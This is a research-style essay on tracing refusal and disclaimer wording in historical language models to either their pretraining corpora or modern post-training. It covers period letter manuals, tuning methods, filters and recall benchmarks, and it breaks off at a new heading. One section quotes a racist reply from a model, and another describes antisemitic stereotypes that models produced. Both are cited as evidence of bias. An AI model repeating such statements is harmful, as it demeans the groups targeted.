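Grammar might be a more reliable guide than stock phrases. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024) had six models continue 12,000 English texts, from academic articles to film scripts, given about the first 500 words of each. They compared the results with what the human author had written next. They counted 66 features from the linguist Douglas Biber's scheme for studying register, including passives, pronouns and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development").

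Two sizes of Llama 3 were available both as base models and as instruction-tuned models, which had been trained further to follow instructions. The table gives the rate of some features as a percentage of the human rate, excluding unusable texts.

| Feature | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3 70B, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | 527 | 261 | 102 |
| Nominalizations | 214 | 151 | 91 |
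| Passives with no agent | 53 | 89 | 98 |
| First-person pronouns | 62 | 108 | 127 |
| Second-person pronouns | 52 | 81 | 110 |
| Hedges | 63 | 67 | 92 |
| "Can", "may", "might", "could" | 104 | 116 | 99 |

The base model used present participial clauses, as in "Stuffing his mouth with cookies, Joe ran out the door", at almost exactly the human rate, so post-training probably caused the excess in the tuned version. Biber's category of hedges covers phrases such as "something like" and "almost" but would miss "it is important to note" and "some argue", so the low figures for hedges don't mean that assistants are unusually direct.

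An assistant's "I" is typical of its refusals but much less so of its essays, which may be as impersonal as an editor's introduction. GPT-4o used fewer first-person pronouns than the human authors, while the tuned Llama used slightly more. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with language models had about half as many pronouns as essays people wrote themselves, and more nouns and adjectives.

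A program using all 66 features could tell human texts from those of any one model with at least 93 percent accuracy. When Reinhart and colleagues tried the same method on scientific abstracts written by humans or by the older model GPT-3.5, accuracy fell to between 51 and 71 percent. Grammar that identifies a model's text in one kind of writing may not identify it in another.

The rate of participial clauses is also weak evidence of who wrote a single short disclaimer, even with a fivefold difference between GPT-4o and the human authors. The human authors used 1.7 of these clauses per 1,000 tokens, which makes GPT-4o's rate about 9. A passage of 70 tokens, roughly the length of the Wilder notice, would contain 0.12 on average at the human rate and 0.63 at GPT-4o's. If the clauses occur independently, 89 percent of human passages of that length would have none, but so would 53 percent of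 GPT-4o's.

In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) objected that a model given 500 words of a text can copy the register from them, so this kind of experiment may mostly measure the model's pretraining. They instead gave seven instruction-tuned models a description of a situation, such as a conversation between certain people or a news story on a certain subject, and let them infer the register. The comparison covered conversation, academic writing, online instructions, stories and news.

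To measure the overall difference, they used the maximum mean discrepancy. This converts each set of texts into an average point in a mathematical space, $\mu_P$ for the human texts and $\mu_Q$ for the model's, and takes the squared distance between the two:

$$\text{MMD}^2(P, Q) = \lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2$$

Two samples of 600 human texts were at most about 0.0025 apart in nearly all cases. Every model was farther than that from the human texts in every register, and conversation was generally the hardest to match. Giving the models up to three human examples helped only a little. The models again overused participial clauses and nominalizations, except in stories by the Qwen models. The ranking of the models changed between registers, so there was no single "assistant register" to look for. A fair test of a suspected preface would need genuine prefaces for comparison.

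*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) compared 12 *New York Times* writers with several models and found that the writers differed more from one another than from the models. An unusual construction may therefore just reflect one writer's style.

### Can modern models imitate period style?

Register would still be useful if modern models couldn't write convincing old prose. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tested whether they could by having models continue passages from books of 1905 to 1914. They then dated the continuations with a program they had trained to estimate when a text was published. GPT-4o's continuations looked like twenty-first-century writing, even when the prompt contained 20 examples of period prose.

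The team compared the estimated dates of the genuine passages with those of each model's continuations using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence for GPT-4o was 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with 20. It was 0.006 for GPT-1914, a small historical model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. But after the team fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a smaller modern model, on about 2,000 pairs of period passages and continuations, its divergence was 0.002, so by this measure it matched the period as closely as GPT-1914 did.

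Human readers did better, although their test was different. The team wrote questions whose answers were in 250 period passages, on subjects that people now understand differently, such as the cause of beriberi. They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on these questions and answers, holding out a different fifth each time. Expert readers then tried to pick the genuine period answer from four unlabelled answers to a question. They chose the genuine answer 56 percent of the time, the fine-tuned model's 30 percent, GPT-4o's 10 percent and the untuned GPT-4o mini's 4 percent.

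The experts scored well above the 25 percent expected from guessing, but they were wrong in 44 percent of cases. They also saw a different model from the one that fooled the automatic judge, which may explain part of the contrast. Theirs had learned from only about 200 examples, a tenth as many as the judge's.

For a historical model, a modern register is therefore better evidence of a passage's source than an old one. If a passage reads like an assistant's essay, a modern source becomes more likely, though a short passage may not show this. Prose that seems to date from 1910 could still come from a modern model trained to write that way. When Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens first asked experts to judge answers one at a time, they found the task difficult and often had to do extra research. The experts still accepted 80 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers as plausible for 1914. A reader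 who finds one odd sentence in a model's output faces much the same difficulty, because there is no genuine passage beside it for comparison.

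## How writers before 1931 refused, warned and qualified

Before calling a phrase modern, we need a period baseline, which is how often it occurs in authentic text from before the cutoff. Letter-writing manuals are a good source of refusals because they contain model letters for readers to copy. *The New Century Standard Letter-Writer* (Chambers, 1900) gave American readers 378 numbered letters about matters from overdue bills to marriage. Chambers labelled 14 of the replies "unfavorable" and paired each with a favorable reply to the same letter.

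### Refusals by letter

In No. 85, a gentleman who owes money to his house decorators writes, "I am really sorry that I am unable to settle the whole" of the bill that day. He encloses $25 and promises to try to send the remaining $73.31 the next month. His letter has an apology, a statement of inability and an alternative, all of which are common in assistant refusals.

Other polite refusals had no "I" or "you", because writers of formal notes referred to themselves by name. In *The Ladies' and Gentleman's Model Letter-Writer*, a London manual from about the 1870s, the model reply to a dinner invitation begins "Mrs. P. regrets extremely that a prior engagement will prevent her". This is a personal answer to a request, but its grammar is closer to that of a printed notice.

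The table sorts this note and seven of Chambers's letters by the features used for modern refusals.

| Letter | Grammatical person | Reason given | Where the refusal comes | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs. P. declines dinner | Third | Prior engagement | Only sentence | None |
| No. 53: a firm refuses credit | "We" to "you" | Knows nothing of the customer's methods | First sentence | Payment in cash |
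| No. 85: a customer can't pay in full | "I" to "you" | None | First sentence | $25 now |
| No. 89: a lady can't pay her dressmaker yet | Third | None | First sentence | Payment within ten days, she hopes |
| No. 103: a friend can't lend $300 | "I" to "you" | Short of money | Third sentence | A loan of $100 |
| No. 178: a lady rejects a stranger's proposal | Third | Withheld | Second sentence | None |
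| No. 186: a lady rejects a poor suitor | "I" to "you" | Her father forbids it | Second sentence | None |
| No. 189: a lady rejects an older suitor | "I" to "you" | Difference in age | First sentence | None |

All eight examples are replies to someone who wanted something, so register doesn't separate them from a chat assistant's refusals. Grammatical person doesn't either, at least for the five letters written as "I" or "we". Position helps a little more, but not in every case. Assistants usually refuse within the first five tokens. The lady in No. 189 writes 17 words of thanks before "I cannot", but "sorry" is the fourth word of No. 85.

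Keyword searches would do badly on these letters. Of seven first-person refusals in Chambers (Nos. 53, 85, 103, 175, 181, 186 and 189), only two contain "sorry", while three ask for forgiveness. Two contain "I cannot", but No. 175 uses it in a compliment, "I cannot but feel honored". The lady in No. 180 writes "I cannot say that I return your affection as you deserve", yet Chambers classes her answer as favorable.

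The letters differ more clearly from assistant refusals in the reasons they give. Their writers cite money, prior engagements, age or a lack of acquaintance, all of which concern the people involved. None cites a danger to the public or a general principle of ethics or law, as assistant refusals usually do. The letters come closest to assistant refusals that cite the system's rules. The father's veto in No. 186 works much as an assistant's guidelines do, and in No. 54 a wholesale firm explains that "it is our rule to ask for references" from new customers.

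### Parliament and the courts

Public officials had stronger reasons to cite rules. In January 1642, Charles I entered the House of Commons to arrest five members and asked the Speaker, William Lenthall, where they were. Lenthall answered that he had neither eyes to see nor tongue to speak except as the House directed him, and begged the king's pardon that he could give no other answer. He apologized, described his role and cited the limits of his instructions, as an assistant may do when it refuses because of its guidelines.

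Witnesses in court more often claimed ignorance. During the proceedings against Queen Caroline in the House of Lords in 1820, her former servant Teodoro Majocchi answered so many questions with "Non mi ricordo" ("I do not remember") that the phrase became a popular joke.

Records of debates and trials often put a question directly before its answer, so a base model can learn from them, without any post-training, that a first-person refusal may follow a request. The corpus that Luo and colleagues used includes 193 million tokens of Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, and 39 million from trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Together these make up only 0.43 percent of the corpus, but Hansard also appears in the post-training data. The team copied the assistant's replies in 15 example dialogues word for word from speeches in debates from 1853 to 1864. If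 a minister declined to answer in one of those speeches, the model would have learned a Victorian refusal as an assistant's reply.

### Notices, cautions and hedges

Editors before 1931 also distanced themselves from what they printed. For decades, the scientific journal *Nature* ran a notice above its letters stating that the editor "does not hold himself responsible for opinions expressed by his correspondents". The notice also stated that he could not undertake to return rejected manuscripts. Like Google's copyright notice, this last statement is a refusal to everyone in advance, although *Nature* put it in the third person.

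Some editors also warned readers about old books. According to the title page of Thomas Bowdler's *Family Shakspeare* (1818), the edition omits words which "cannot with propriety be read aloud in a family". This editorial comment on offensive language is in the third person, appears at the front of the book, and predates talkie's cutoff by more than a century.

Having a book as its subject does not make a sentence distinctive either. In *How to Write Letters*, Crowther (1922) calls it absurd to write any letter by rule, then concedes that one can learn the best usage, "and that is all that this book attempts to present". This is grammatically close to an editorial disclaimer such as "This edition preserves language that modern readers may find offensive."

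Cautions at the front of a book can also be part of the original text. Chambers's manual opens with a rhyme about putting words in ink, which ends "'Twill do no harm to stop and think." In the Project Gutenberg file, the rhyme, from 1900, comes shortly after a permission notice, a release date of 2018 and a transcriber's note about typefaces. A program that deleted everything before the title page would remove the rhyme along with the modern text.

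Hedges in the letters can also sound like an assistant's, though in these two examples the writers qualify what they know and still answer the question. In No. 115, a mother asked about a school replies that she "can hardly express an opinion" on her daughter's progress after so short a time there. She believes the living is fairly good but adds that "delicate children require especial care and attention". In No. 57, a bank reports that it has no personal knowledge of a firm's standing, then says that its inquiries have turned up nothing in the firm's favor.

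Balanced framing is harder to match in writing from before 1931. Crowther writes that some people miss the ceremonious letter and others the "literary" one. This resembles the "some argue, while others" pattern, but both groups miss an older kind of letter, and in the next sentence Crowther disagrees with the first group, comparing the ceremonious letter to a powdered wig. An assistant would be more likely to leave the question open. Encyclopedias are a more natural source of impersonal, even-handed prose, and the model's Hugging Face page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, lists them among the sources of the model's tuning examples.

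### How common was "sorry"?

A baseline requires counts, because individual letters show only that a wording was possible. The linguist Mattias Jacobsson counted apologies in the Corpus of English Dialogues, a collection of trials, plays and other dialogue from 1560 to 1760.

| Expression | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Pardon", in phrases such as "I beg your pardon" | 156 | 46% |
| "Excuse me" | 56 | 17% |
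| "Forgive me" | 44 | 13% |
| "(I am) sorry" | 42 | 12% |
| "(I am) afraid" | 39 | 12% |
| "I apologize" | 1 | 0.3% |

For comparison, Jacobsson cites a study of modern British speech in which "sorry" or "I'm sorry" made up 83.7 percent of apologies. He warns that writers and printers had filtered the older dialogue, whereas the modern corpus records actual speech. The difference is still large enough to suggest a real change in how people apologised.

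The change also affects grammatical person. *Apologies in French and English* discusses work by the linguists Andreas Jucker and Irma Taavitsainen, who noted that "pardon me" and "excuse me" ask the other person to do something, while "I am sorry" describes the speaker's own feelings. Asking "you" for pardon is therefore more typical of early modern dialogue, while only reporting the speaker's regret is more typical of today.

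These counts stop 170 years before talkie's cutoff, and they cover apologies in general rather than refusals. The seven letters from Chambers are closer in date, and requests for forgiveness are more common in them than "sorry". But they were written as examples for readers to follow, mostly in courtship, and people may have been blunter in person.

A search that finds nothing also needs careful reading. Suppose that a phrase occurs independently at a rate of $p$ per token. The chance of finding no copies in $N$ tokens is about $e^{-pN}$, which falls to 5 percent when $pN$ is about 3. With 95 percent confidence, an empty search therefore shows only that

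$$p < \frac{3}{N}$$

If someone searched the 39 million tokens of Old Bailey text for "I can't help you with that" and found nothing, the phrase could still occur as often as once in 13 million tokens. At that rate, it would appear about 4,000 times in the 54 billion tokens of the whole corpus. The count could be even higher, because people write things in letters and novels that they would not say at a trial.

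### Cues that separate the periods

Set phrases are better evidence of assistant-style writing than single words. "I", "sorry", "unable" and "cannot" were ordinary words in 1900, but "As an AI language model" could hardly have been written then.

The cue in that phrase is the term "AI language model" rather than the idea of a talking machine, which period fiction already had. In an American children's novel of 1907, a clockwork man turns down dinner because he is merely a machine, and later tells a prisoner that he can't feel sorrow or joy. Chat assistants often say something similar about feelings. A historical model that called itself a machine might therefore be drawing on period fiction. If it called itself a machine whenever it refused, its post-training would be a more likely source.

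Appeals to present-day standards are useful only if the reader can tell which present is meant. Crowther, writing in 1922, remarks that the old formal openings are not seen so much "nowadays", and Bowdler judged Shakespeare by the manners of 1818. Both were looking back at an earlier time, as Wilder did in 2008. A model with a 1913 cutoff that described the attitudes of 1913 as outdated would be treating its own present as the past. Few writers of 1913 had reason to do that, except reformers, who did call their contemporaries' views outdated.

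A passage can also sound too old. Underwood and colleagues report that when GPT-6, an OpenAI model, writes as if in 1884, an automatic judge usually dates the result to within four years. But the model exaggerates the period, with misplaced "thees" and "thous" in dialogue and excessively pious women. Authentic letters can be much plainer. The friend in No. 103 explains that he is "pretty hard up" and doesn't want to leave an old friend "in a hole". A reader who expected everyone in 1900 to sound ceremonious might mistake these phrases for modern intrusions.

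### What the manuals mean for talkie

Chambers's manual is one of four old books whose title pages Levine and colleagues show as examples of talkie's first tuning material. The others are an etiquette manual from 1859, a parlor guide from about 1895 and a book of practical formulas from 1914. If talkie answers a user with "I regret that I cannot", the wording could come entirely from books of this kind, though post-training would still have caused the refusal.

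How likely this is depends on how the team divided the letters into pairs, which they do not describe. One method, suggested by Chambers's headings such as "Answer to the Above", is to make the request the user's turn and the reply the assistant's. A model trained on such pairs would learn to refuse the person addressing it. Another method is to write an instruction such as "Write a letter declining a proposal of marriage" and use the same reply as the response. The assistant's turn would be identical, but the model would learn to do what the user asked.

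Even with the first method, the manual would teach the model little about what to refuse. For each of his 14 unfavorable answers, Chambers gives a favorable answer to the same letter, so the training data would contain both an acceptance and a rejection of the same proposal. The model would learn how to phrase a refusal but not how to single out dangerous requests. If talkie consistently refused questions about explosives and gave the risk of harm as its reason, the manuals would be an unlikely source of that pattern. The later stages of its training, which used current models as judge and conversation partner, would be a more likely source, even if the refusals were phrased like a letter from 1900.

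## What released historical models have shown

The source of Talkie's wording is hard to trace because both stages of its training could affect it. Several other historical models have had only pretraining, so a modern phrase in their output must come from the corpus or the prompt, or be a chance combination of old words.

### Models without post-training

TimeCapsuleLLM is Grigorian's series of models trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875. The texts come from Project Gutenberg and the Internet Archive, and the models only continue a prompt, as Kocur notes. An early version, v0.5, wrote mostly grammatical Victorian sentences but produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Luo and colleagues attribute the phrase to a model in the series with 1.3 billion parameters. Chat training can't explain the phrase in either case, because the models had none.

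This is a clear example of a scanning project's wording getting into a historical model's output. But a mark repeated on every page is much easier to learn than a disclaimer, so a model that reproduces the mark may not have learned any disclaimers.

Kocur tried to keep such marks out of the Polish models. During the corpus audit, Kocur excluded the 38 documents that contained "digitized by" and the 641 that contained "copyright", then searched the models' output for modern markers. The largest model, with 349 million parameters, produced none in 64 continuations of neutral prompts. The 107-million-parameter model produced a marker in one of 64, the same rate as in genuine text from the corpus.

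These figures offer limited reassurance. With no markers in 64 continuations, the true rate could still be as high as 4.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Bielik, a modern Polish model, also produced none in 64 when the prompt began with a header describing the text as an excerpt from a 1905 newspaper. Its training text is full of modern Polish, so a lack of markers in the output is weak evidence of what a corpus contains. The markers are also terms such as "gestapo" and "ISBN", and a disclaimer written in ordinary words would contain none of them.

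On sensitive subjects, the Polish models reproduced the prejudice of their sources. Kocur gave two of them the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", and both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller model produced the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and the larger one invented population figures that contradicted each other. Kocur describes no caution in either column and takes the prejudice as evidence that the models learned from their sources without sanitising them. However, there was only one sample from each model, and the heading was very likely to prompt hostile material.

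*Lüshi-1840* gives an example of later wording that resembles an editor's note and came from the pretraining corpus. The first version of this Chinese model was supposed to be trained on text only up to 1840, but its corpus contained much later material. Given the words "The fire-wheel carriage is", which use a mid-nineteenth-century term for a train, it continued, "what is now called a train". After its builder re-dated the corpus, a new model continued the same words with "so named because it has the force of fire".

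The first continuation is an impersonal explanatory note written from a later "now", and the model that produced it had no post-training. But *Lüshi-1840* presents it as one of two illustrations chosen from fourteen prompts. The two models also differed in more than the dates of their texts, since a quarter of the first model's training text was worked arithmetic from an unrelated experiment.

The corrected corpus still contains modern notes. One medical classic has 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor, and 38 books have circled footnote markers. None of the tests in *Lüshi-1840* would detect this material from the model's output. Samples from a historical model can therefore show no editorial apparatus even when its training text contains a good deal of it.

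### Mr. Chatterbox, GPT-1900 and Ranke-4B

Trip Venturella trained Mr. Chatterbox, a small model with 340 million parameters, on 28,035 British Library books from 1837 to 1899. Its model card states that it has "absolutely no training inputs from after 1899". Willison (2026) explains in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model* that this is true only of the pretraining. Venturella first tried to make the model conversational with plays by Oscar Wilde and George Bernard Shaw, but they contained too few exchanges, and dialogue extracted from the books gave poor results. Venturella then had two modern models, Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, write conversations for the post-training.

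Mr. Chatterbox's replies still sound Victorian. When a user asked how to behave at dinner, it answered, "My good fellow", and supposed that "such trivialities could not engage your attention". This is probably a failure to answer rather than a refusal learned from the synthetic conversations, since Willison found that the model rarely gave a useful answer to anything and compared it to a Markov chain, a much simpler kind of text generator. The reply could be mistaken for a period refusal because it withholds the advice the user wanted.

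GPT-1900, a 3.29-billion-parameter model with a cutoff of 1900, was tuned similarly. According to Luo and colleagues, its post-training used replies that modern language models had written freely. If either model refused a request the way a chat assistant does, the synthetic replies would be the first place to look for the cause, however old the pretraining books were.

Ranke-4B is a family of models with 4 billion parameters and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Göttlich and colleagues dropped documents from sources with doubtful dates. If a document had several possible dates, they used the latest. During training, they checked that the model was learning facts from before the cutoff and none from after it.

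The rule about dates should exclude an 1850 novel reissued in 2008 if the catalogue gives both years. It would not exclude a scan of the 1850 edition with a digitization notice at the front, because the notice doesn't change the catalogue date. The check on facts could miss the notice too, since a sentence about how a library preserved a book contains no historical event to ask about. Ranke-4B was also tuned on question formats and on staying in character, which could introduce modern phrasing if the examples were modern.

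### Talkie's old examples and modern judge

Talkie has 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930. Levine and colleagues pretrained it on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They list misdated modern documents, and introductions and footnotes added later, as sources of leakage. To filter these out, they used a classifier that looked for anachronistic word sequences and judged each document as a whole. This probably works better on a misdated modern book than on a long old book with a short modern introduction, where almost all of the word sequences are old.

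Talkie still reproduces some later facts. In one conversation, it correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The announcement's text attributes this answer to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version, but the caption under the conversation attributes it to the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model also reproduces some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues blame the pretraining filter for the Roosevelt answer. That is plausible, but the conversation alone can't confirm it, because a chat model has also been through post-training.

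The post-training had three stages. In the first, the team tuned the base model on the old manuals and reference books described earlier. In the second, talkie wrote replies to synthetic prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model from Anthropic, judged them. The team then applied direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of replies to the same prompt. In its standard form, it minimizes

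$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the reply the judge preferred and $y_l$ is the other reply. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a fixed reference copy. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training responds to a change. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable and the other less probable, each compared with the reference copy. During training, Sonnet's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

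After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter version of talkie was "speaking in listicles". Levine and colleagues mention this only in a parenthesis, without an example or a count, but they regard it as a sign that feedback from a modern model makes talkie anachronistic.

The listicles show how the two stages of training can combine. Because the method was "online", talkie wrote the replies that Sonnet compared. Sonnet's preferences could make numbered lists more common, but Sonnet did not supply the words. Old cookbooks and books of formulas are full of numbered steps, so talkie could already write them, but the habit of answering ordinary questions that way was modern. A mild caution could become a habit in the same way, if talkie sometimes wrote one in the style of an old household manual and Sonnet rated those replies more highly.

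The third stage was another round of tuning, on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6, a larger, modern model from Anthropic. Levine and colleagues don't specify whether talkie learned to predict Opus's turns or only its own. Even if it learned only its own, Opus's phrasing could still influence it, because people and models tend to answer in the register they are addressed in.

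### A warning from outside the model

The public chat page for talkie can also display modern wording that talkie did not generate. *The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026) shows an exchange in which a user asked whether talkie would let a Black professor teach its child. Talkie replied, "I would not let a black professor teach my child", because the association would be "injurious", and added that the races should be kept separate. A notice under the answer described the content as "potentially inappropriate".

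A second screenshot shows the same question, but the notice "This message has been flagged as potentially inappropriate" replaces the answer, with a button to show the message anyway. According to Polay and colleagues, the team added this safeguard after the release. It is a separate model in the Qwen3Guard family that checks both the user's messages and talkie's replies.

The notice comes from the website, not from either stage of talkie's training, and would not appear if a user downloaded the model and ran it without the website. Because the notice is impersonal, like an editorial disclaimer, and appears where a chat assistant's refusal would, someone who copied the conversation into a document might well conclude that talkie had learned it from a modern edition or from Claude's ratings.

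The hidden answer begins with "I would not", gives a potential harm as the reason, and is addressed to someone who has just asked a question. These are all common features of an assistant-style refusal, but talkie has answered the question and is refusing only the imaginary professor. A keyword search that included "I would not" would wrongly count the answer as a refusal.

Polay and colleagues object to the safeguard because it doesn't explain what is wrong with the content. They would prefer a warning that the answer is incomplete and represents, at best, a narrow view of the past. They also criticise the team for rejecting the usual safety training as a source of bias, when choosing easily available books had already introduced bias. Their criticism of the corpus is reasonable, but training talkie to give such warnings itself would make its wording harder to study. The warnings would be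 part of the model's own output, and a reader could no longer exclude them by switching off the filter.

### TypewriterLM's restricted vocabulary

Luo and colleagues tried to avoid modern phrasing in post-training by controlling the wording. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Before pretraining it on 54 billion tokens, they removed web addresses, title-page imprints, the names of editors and shorthand writers, and the library stamps mentioned earlier.

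They also discarded any paragraph in the Harvard books shorter than 100 characters, to remove fragments left by character recognition. This filter would also remove some short notices. The invented sentence "This edition preserves language that modern readers may find offensive" has about 70 characters, so the filter would delete it if it stood alone as a paragraph. The Wilder notice is several times longer and would survive.

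For post-training, the team built replies from passages in old documents. A program accepted a reply $y$ to be paired with an instruction only if every word $w$ in it met the condition

$$w \in V(p) \cup A \quad \text{for all } w \in y$$

$V(p)$ is the set of words in the source passage $p$, and $A$ is a short list of words allowed in any reply. Numbers also had to appear in the passage. The program allowed for some differences in word endings and hyphens and some errors in character recognition, and rejected everything else.

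The first dataset has 1,000 of these replies, chosen with the help of a modern model that ranked them by quality. Claude Opus wrote the matching instructions, and people reviewed them. A variant adds 30 longer dialogues. For a second dataset, the team trained TypewriterLM's base model to write instructions for other replies. A modern model then filtered the pairs, leaving 287,860.

This method blocks most new vocabulary. It would reject "As an AI language model" for any passage from before 1913. But the allowed list includes pronouns, auxiliary verbs and conjunctions, because replies need them to be grammatical, so the method doesn't control grammatical person. A reply could use "I" and "you" even if the passage was an impersonal description of a steam engine.

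A refusal can also consist almost entirely of such words. "I cannot do that" contains a pronoun, two verbs that can serve as auxiliaries, and "that", so it could probably pass with any passage. "I'm sorry, but I can't help you with that" would need a passage containing "sorry" and "help", neither of which is rare. The check is equally weak against editorial disclaimers. "Modern readers may find this offensive" uses only words that were in print before 1913, and it would pass with a passage containing "modern", "readers", "find" and "offensive".

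Although the requirement doesn't test for refusals or disclaimers, it does make such sentences less likely, because the team built the replies from the content of old passages, and few passages would lead naturally to an apology for being unable to help.

### Recall before and after tuning

To test whether historical models contain information about events after their cutoffs, Luo and colleagues built a benchmark called HISTORY-EVENT. They collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and removed those whose descriptions gave away the year. They then kept the 1,744 that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a modern Google model, could date and explain. The benchmark tests whether a historical model can identify each event and its date.

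Gemini scored the answers in two ways. The strict score required the correct year and some correct information that was not in the question. The relaxed score did not require the year. The table gives the percentage of events that each model recalled.

| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 2.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
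| Talkie, tuned | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on the small dataset | 3.6 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on the large dataset | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900, tuned | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Talkie's relaxed recall of earlier events rose from 8.8 to 53.3 percent after tuning, or from about 63 events to 383. Post-training is unlikely to have taught talkie about the roughly 320 additional events. The base model had probably learned about most of them from its corpus but did not answer the questions.

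TypewriterLM is better evidence for this explanation. Its relaxed recall rose from about 35 events to 118 after tuning on only 1,030 examples, with replies taken from old documents. A few of those examples may have described events on the test, but they could hardly account for the whole increase.

Talkie's recall of events after 1930 also rose, from 0.3 to 0.9 percent, or from three events to nine out of 1,025. Recall of earlier events grew sixfold. If tuning had made the later facts already in the model easier to elicit by the same factor, three would have become about 18. The increase to nine therefore doesn't suggest that post-training added later facts, although the numbers are too small to rule it out. Some of the nine could also be lucky guesses, because the relaxed score doesn't require the year.

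A second measurement points the same way. Luo and colleagues calculated how surprising each event's description was to a model, in bits per byte:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{\text{NLL}}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes}}$$

Descriptions of later events took 1.41 times as many bits per byte as descriptions of earlier ones for talkie's base model, and 1.42 times as many for the tuned model. Bits per byte measure negative log-likelihood, which is larger when the model assigns the text a lower probability. If post-training had taught talkie a lot of later history, the ratio should have fallen.

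The same reasoning applies to phrases. Suppose a base model has learned a caution from a modern preface and writes it in one reply out of 1,000. Someone who reads 50 replies has a 95 percent chance of never seeing it. If a judge used in post-training then favours replies with cautions and the rate rises to one in ten, the reader can expect to see about five in the next 50. The reader might wrongly conclude that post-training introduced the caution, when it only made it more common.

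So a phrase that appears only after tuning may still come from pretraining. Tuning can make a phrase more frequent through a judge's preferences, as with the listicles, or teach the model a format in which the phrase fits. In both cases, the phrase appears because of post-training, but its wording comes from the corpus. Removing the preface would not change the judge's preference, and the model might satisfy it with other words.

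HISTORY-EVENT can't settle such cases because it tests knowledge of events. Luo and colleagues traced some leaked facts to particular volumes, but they warn that a model may also have absorbed social values from after 1913. They write that such values are "difficult to detect" because someone has to elicit particular responses and judge them. A disclaimer about outdated attitudes expresses later values, so a model could produce one even if it scored zero on later events.

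### Selected examples and missing controls

These builders and critics quote outputs that include a scanning mark, later facts and prejudiced opinions, but no stock refusals or editorial disclaimers. This doesn't show that either is rare, because people usually quote outputs that are striking or support their argument. Polay and colleagues wanted to show that talkie makes bigoted statements without historical context, so they had little reason to quote a cautious answer, and they don't report how many questions they asked. Willison's post shows only two exchanges.

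The wording of the questions may matter as well. Luo and colleagues rewrote a modern test of common sense in older prose, changing "baking cookies", for example, to "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0. Since historical models respond to the style of a prompt, a question about "outdated attitudes" in twenty-first-century English might be more likely to elicit any modern prefaces in the corpus than the same question in the language of 1900.

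Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same architecture, on text from the web. The twin is an imperfect control because it differs from talkie in more than the date of its training text. Web pages also differ from old books in subject, genre and quality of transcription, and the released twin is a base model with no matching post-training.

Underwood and colleagues included the twin in their comparison of how well models represent the years from 1831 to 1930. One part of the test measured which of several given answers a model rated most probable, and some of the wrong answers were anachronistic in style. When the task was to write a short passage for a particular historical setting, talkie's base model rated the genuine period answer most probable 24.9 percent of the time, the tuned version 23.8 percent and the twin 13.6 percent. Tuning had barely weakened talkie's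 tendency to favor period prose. However, this part of the test scored answers that other people had written, so it would not detect habits in talkie's own replies, such as listicles.

The lack of a good control also affects research on people. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 240 participants to talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5, a current OpenAI model. Participants then predicted whether their model would judge various situations good, bad or neither. Compared with the GPT-5.5 group, the talkie group became less inclined to think that people were more moral in the past.

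Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that no available model differs from a historical one in its cutoff alone, so they can't attribute the effect entirely to talkie's cutoff. They also require the cutoff to hold for the whole system that participants use, including anything added after pretraining. If talkie's replies had contained cautions from a judge model released in 2026, participants would have based their impression of 1930 partly on that model's preferences.

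*Lüshi-1840* comes closer to a controlled comparison. Its builder trained two smaller base models with the same architecture and training schedule, one on the corpus meant to end at 1840 and the other on that corpus plus 2.7 percent more text from later court records and books. On histories of China, the two models performed almost identically for every decade up to the 1810s, then diverged from the 1820s, where the added court records began. The comparison measured how well the models predicted accounts of events, but a builder could test wording the same way by adding modern prefaces to one of two identical corpora.

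## When the form of a passage points to the wrong source

A reader who goes by form alone can wrongly attribute a base model's apology to post-training, or a chat model's impersonal caution to a modern edition. There is good evidence that both mistakes can happen, though nearly all of it comes from modern models.

### Base models that refuse

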